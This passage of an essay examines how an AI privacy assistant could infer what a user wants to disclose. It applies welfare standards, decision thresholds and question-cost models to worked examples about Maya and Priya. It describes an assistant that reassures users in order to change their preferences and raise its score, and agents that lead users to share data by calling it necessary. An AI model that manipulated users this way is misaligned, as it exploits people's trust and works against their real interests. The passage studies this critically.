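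The standard produces a range when applied to prices. If Maya would pay at most $1 for anonymity but would want at least $4 to give it up, the assistant should keep her purchases anonymous when the identified card holds less than $1 extra, and take the identified card when it holds more than $4 extra. In the mall the difference was $2, which is between those amounts, so the standard doesn't determine which card to choose.

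That is its main weakness, because people need the most help where their choices conflict. Also, a single confusing page can cancel a verdict that every other page supports. Bernheim and Rangel allow the analyst to exclude choices made while people were confused or manipulated. If we exclude the choices Maya made while she was wrong about how long restaurants keep numbers, she shares on both kinds of page. The standard then favours sharing, but only because we decided to exclude those choices.

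Economists could instead try to work out what makes a person better off and set aside any choice that doesn't. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bernheim argues that inferring or measuring well-being has serious conceptual difficulties of its own. This seems right for privacy, since nobody has a good measure of how much better off Maya is when a restaurant doesn't have her phone number.

### Policies and norms

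A policy that Maya states in advance covers many requests and doesn't depend on how any one page looks. But she may not have thought of a restaurant that deletes numbers, or one that requires a number to hold a table. People can also approve a description of their preferences that predicts their answers poorly. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, had a language model describe 12 people from their survey answers about their values, personality and home, and then let them correct the description in an interview. Most came to feel that their agent represented them well. But when the people and their agents separately answered questions about home energy use, agreement was mixed. The agents' answers were more decisive than the people's and varied less from one agent to the next than the people's did from person to person.

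Fell suggests that taking part in the design may produce too much trust, though twelve participants are too few to establish that. But the study covered energy partly because people rarely have settled views on it, so an agent may help form the preference it is meant to describe. The same could easily happen with a policy on location records.

Norms let an assistant handle a request it has no history for, and protect people from requests they wouldn't think to refuse. But they often permit more than one answer. Once the researchers have told Maya that they will link her name to her purchases, the norms of shopping don't determine whether she should accept this for $2. Norms also work poorly for anyone who wants more or less privacy than most people.

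Which standard seems best depends partly on why Maya's choices shift. If she has false beliefs, there is a good case for acting on what she would choose with full information. If she avoids looking at what she gives up, there is a good case for following a policy she wrote with those losses in view. If she forms her preferences while choosing, the assistant can't use any of the five standards to uncover an earlier preference.

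### Should preferences be the target at all?

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that an assistant shouldn't aim to satisfy preferences. People construct their preferences from reasons and values, so a preference is only evidence of what matters to them. They accept that aiming at informed preferences is a partial solution, because people do learn and reconsider. It fails when values change in other ways, such as through drift, deliberate effort or adaptation to oppressive or addictive surroundings. Someone who has spent ten years on platforms that expose everything may stop minding exposure, but the later preference isn't necessarily better informed than the earlier one.

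Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead have an assistant follow standards appropriate to its role. By those standards, a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person wants, or that a preference in one context carries over to another. It leaves hard choices to the person and helps them choose well, respects the values behind their requests, and takes account of other people. It still has to learn each user's preferences, but it uses them as information about how to help. They think an ordinary reward function is adequate for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, in which people are willing to trade off their values against each other.

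This works quite well for Maya's phone number. A good assistant would tell her that the restaurant deletes numbers and let her decide. It is less useful when she can't be reached and the table will be gone in five minutes. It also doesn't solve the gift-card case, because the assistant would still have to describe one of the cards first.

Later work has mostly accepted the criticism. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) traces the training methods behind chatbots to the economic theory that choices reveal preferences, and doubts that they capture human values. A research brief from IEAI (2026), an institute at the Technical University of Munich, points out that some preferences reflect people's needs better than others.

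*Position* (2026), which wants AI to follow people's aspirations and not their flaws, also rejects preference matching, but its deeper objection is that even coherent preferences that a community regards as legitimate often damage society. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone affected to negotiate the standards for AI systems. *Position* argues that a negotiation among people with unacceptable values may end up endorsing those values, so a fixed minimum has to come first. If most of a family thinks a husband may track his wife's phone, for instance, a negotiated standard might allow tracking that a fixed minimum could forbid. The worry is reasonable for tracking, but a fixed minimum leaves most everyday decisions open, because neither answer to the restaurant would breach any plausible minimum.

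### When the assistant changes the preference

An assistant that recommends sharing, or fills in the box for Maya, influences the choices it later learns from. Suppose an assistant sets the default for Goldin and Reck's imaginary customers to whatever most of them chose last month. If it begins with sharing off, 40% share, so it leaves sharing off. If it begins with sharing on, 65% share, so it leaves sharing on. Either default produces data that seem to justify keeping it. An assistant's explanations can also affect what people share. Wu and colleagues found that users shared unneeded data in 78.2% of cases in which the agent presented it as necessary.

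Carroll and colleagues' model of changing reward functions shows why a system might go further and change the person. Suppose that each week an assistant can either do nothing or reassure Priya that sharing is safe and then share her shopping history. As before, sharing costs her $2 when she is guarded and is worth $1 when she is relaxed. Doing nothing is worth zero. Reassurance leaves her relaxed the following week, while doing nothing leaves her guarded. She starts out guarded. If the assistant reassures her every week for *n* weeks, and we add up what each week is worth to her at the time, the total is

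$$-2 + (n - 1) = n - 3$$

An assistant that maximizes this total will change Priya's preferences whenever it plans more than three weeks ahead. Over ten weeks the total is $7, but at the start Priya would have valued those weeks at −$20.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find a flaw in each. Here is what they would lead to for Priya over ten weeks:

| How the assistant scores its actions | What it does | Weakness of the objective |
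|---|---|---|
| By her state in each week | Reassures and shares | Rewards changing her |
| By her state at the end | Reassures and shares | Ignores her earlier objections |
| By her state at the start | Nothing | Can lock in whatever she wanted first |
| By the states she would have been in without it | Nothing | Can't help her do better than she would have alone |
| By her state in each week, but without altering how her states change | Nothing | May allow almost no action |
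| By this week alone | Nothing | Overlooks later harm, and limits what the system can do |
| By one state that the designer selects | Depends on the state | Somebody has to justify the selection |
| By whether any state rates the result worse than doing nothing | Nothing | May allow only inaction |

Carroll and colleagues observe that the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback resembles scoring by the final state, because people judge a response after reading it. A privacy assistant trained on how satisfied users feel after a disclosure would have the same incentive, and might score higher by soothing users than by protecting them. But if the reassurance is true and Priya's fear is groundless, an assistant that never reassures her has let her down.

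The last objective in the table applies much the same test to a person's states that Bernheim and Rangel apply to frames. They prove that, under certain conditions, their standard is equivalent to treating each frame as a separate self and calling something an improvement only if every self prefers it. Carroll and colleagues compare each action with doing nothing, but acknowledge that doing nothing can be hard to define. This is a problem for privacy because, if the booking page has already filled in Maya's number, an assistant that books the table without changing that box discloses her number.

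### Confiding in an AI

There is some evidence that using an AI changes whom people want to confide in. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people to recall a recent emotional experience and say whether they would rather discuss it with a chatbot or with another participant. They then randomly assigned each person to one or the other for a five-minute text conversation. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The difference appeared regardless of which partner people had originally wanted.

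Most of this gap seems to come from the effect of talking to a person, rather than from a strong pull towards AI. Before the conversations, about 68% of the AI group and 62% of the human group had chosen the AI. Afterwards, the AI group had barely moved overall, while the human group had moved about 17 points towards people. This comparison is rough because the two questions were worded slightly differently.

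The researchers' longer study, with OpenAI, is better evidence of a shift towards AI. In that study, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, on topics the researchers assigned at random.

| Assigned topics | Would choose AI for personal issues, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% |
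| Everyone | 25.4% | 31.9% |

Participants could choose both partners, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. People who kept to non-personal topics hardly changed, so the passage of a month alone doesn't explain the drop. The results cover fewer than half of the 2,539 people who enrolled, and they record what people said they would do, not whom they later confided in.

It is harder to say whether this influence was bad. In the experiments, people who had talked to the AI rated it as more supportive and less judgmental than they had expected. If those ratings were accurate, these people had learned something about the AI, and the full-information standard would favour their later preference. But talking to a sympathetic chatbot does not teach people where its logs go, so they could become more willing to confide without better understanding what confiding involves.

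*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) concludes that designers should regulate how AI systems affect people's preferences, because even asking about a preference helps to form it. Kanwal and Tran want preferences to develop in ways that are coherent, well informed, free of manipulation and acceptable to the person on reflection. This at least makes the influence explicit. But somebody still has to decide which changes meet those conditions, and if designers decide badly, a system built to steer people's preferences could be worse than one that influences them carelessly.

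### How sure should an assistant be before it shares?

An assistant can sometimes act without settling which standard is correct, if the stakes are lopsided enough. Let *p* be the probability that Maya would approve of a disclosure, *B* the benefit if she would, and *L* the loss if she wouldn't. If withholding is worth zero, the assistant should share only when

$$pB - (1 - p)L > 0, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{L}{L + B}$$

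Suppose an unwanted, irreversible disclosure would harm a user nine times as much as a convenient booking would help her. The assistant would then have to be more than 90% sure that she would agree to the disclosure. If she could undo it, the harm might only equal the benefit, and the assistant would need to be more than 50% sure. The best recent models correctly predicted 72% to 85% of people's answers in the studies that gave the models a record of past decisions. A model can be more confident than that about particular requests, but a 90% threshold would rule out acting on an average one.

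The calculation needs a single *p*, and framing can produce two. Say that Maya would approve 95% of the time on a page with her number filled in and 70% of the time on an empty one. If *w* is the weight the assistant gives to the filled-in page, its overall probability is

$$p = 0.95w + 0.70(1 - w)$$

This exceeds 90% only if *w* is above 0.8. With equal weights it is 82.5%, so the assistant should withhold. If Maya could reverse the disclosure, the threshold is 50%, and the assistant should share regardless of which page is the better guide. The frame affects the decision only when the threshold lies between the two probabilities.

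In the mall data, about 48% of the women who started with the anonymous card ended up with the identified one, as did 90% of those who started with the identified card. The average of the two figures is 69%. An assistant acting for a new shopper should therefore take the extra $2 if a mistake in either direction would be equally bad, but keep her anonymous if wrongly identifying her would be nine times as bad as wrongly keeping her anonymous. How bad a mistake would be can also depend on the frame, since people put a higher price on privacy they have than on privacy they lack. If wrongly identifying Maya were nine times as bad at her selling price but only three times as bad at her buying price, using the buying price would lower the probability needed to justify identifying her from 90% to 75%.

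The weights also need a justification. If one page brings out what Maya wants, *w* is the assistant's confidence that it has identified that page. If she forms a new preference on each page, no page is the right one, and the designer who picks *w* is making a policy decision about how much each page should count.

### When to ask

Asking Maya avoids much of this guesswork and can also correct her false beliefs. At the start of Fell's study, all participants wanted an agent that gave advice and acted only with explicit permission. But people tire of answering, which Zhang and colleagues call *privacy fatigue*. Their proposed assistant would ask the user only when it was very uncertain or the context was new. ARIEL also asks when past decisions don't settle a request.

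We can add the cost of a question, *c*, to the calculation. If Maya answers as she really wants, asking is worth *pB* − *c*. This is better than both sharing and withholding without a question when

$$\frac{c}{B} < p < 1 - \frac{c}{L}$$

For a benefit of 1 and a loss of 9, this gives:

| Cost of one question | Ask when the probability of approval is between |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% and 99% |
| 0.5 | 50% and 94% |
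| 0.9 | Never |

The assistant should ask the user about nearly everything when questions are little burden, but asking so many questions makes them burdensome.

Fatigue also makes answers worse. Suppose a request has a 70% chance of approval and the burden of answering a question is 0.1. If Maya reads carefully, asking is worth 0.6. If she is so tired that she agrees to 30% of the requests she doesn't want, her mistakes reduce that value by 0.81 on average, to −0.21. She would be better off if the assistant withheld her number without asking. This is a good reason to ask only about disclosures that are serious or hard to reverse, and to treat an unanswered question as a refusal.

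### Asking again after the event

Even if Maya answers carefully, she does so before seeing what the restaurant does with her number. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose asking people twice in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*. Their browser extension, BITE, asks users to rate a chatbot conversation as soon as it ends. If BITE later detects a related event, such as a booking confirmation email, it asks whether they would now rate the conversation differently.

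In a two-week trial, eight people rated 182 conversations and gave follow-up answers on 71 of them. When they changed their rating of how much they trusted the chatbot's answer, they mostly lowered it, and they attributed this more to checking the advice elsewhere than to the passage of time. The evidence is thin because the change in trust was only just significant (*p* = 0.045) and trust was one of six qualities they rated. The trial does show that asking a follow-up question is practical.

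For privacy, an assistant could ask Maya about the disclosure when she books and again a month later, when she would know whether the restaurant had started sending her offers. But many harms, such as a leaked number, give no such signal. The assistant would also have to monitor her email and browsing to know when to ask. BITE stores browsing records on the user's own computer and requests permission before sending any of them to researchers, so learning people's preferences this way requires them to make another decision about disclosure.

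The restaurant already has Maya's phone number by the time she gives a second rating, so that rating can only improve later decisions. Gebreegziabher and colleagues don't treat either rating as the correct one. An assistant that always trusted the later rating would have a reason to make people feel content afterward, whether or not it had served them well. It would do better to record what happened between the two ratings. A lower rating after a month of marketing calls is a good reason to withhold the number next time, but a higher rating after the assistant has reassured Maya is weak evidence that she wants to share it.
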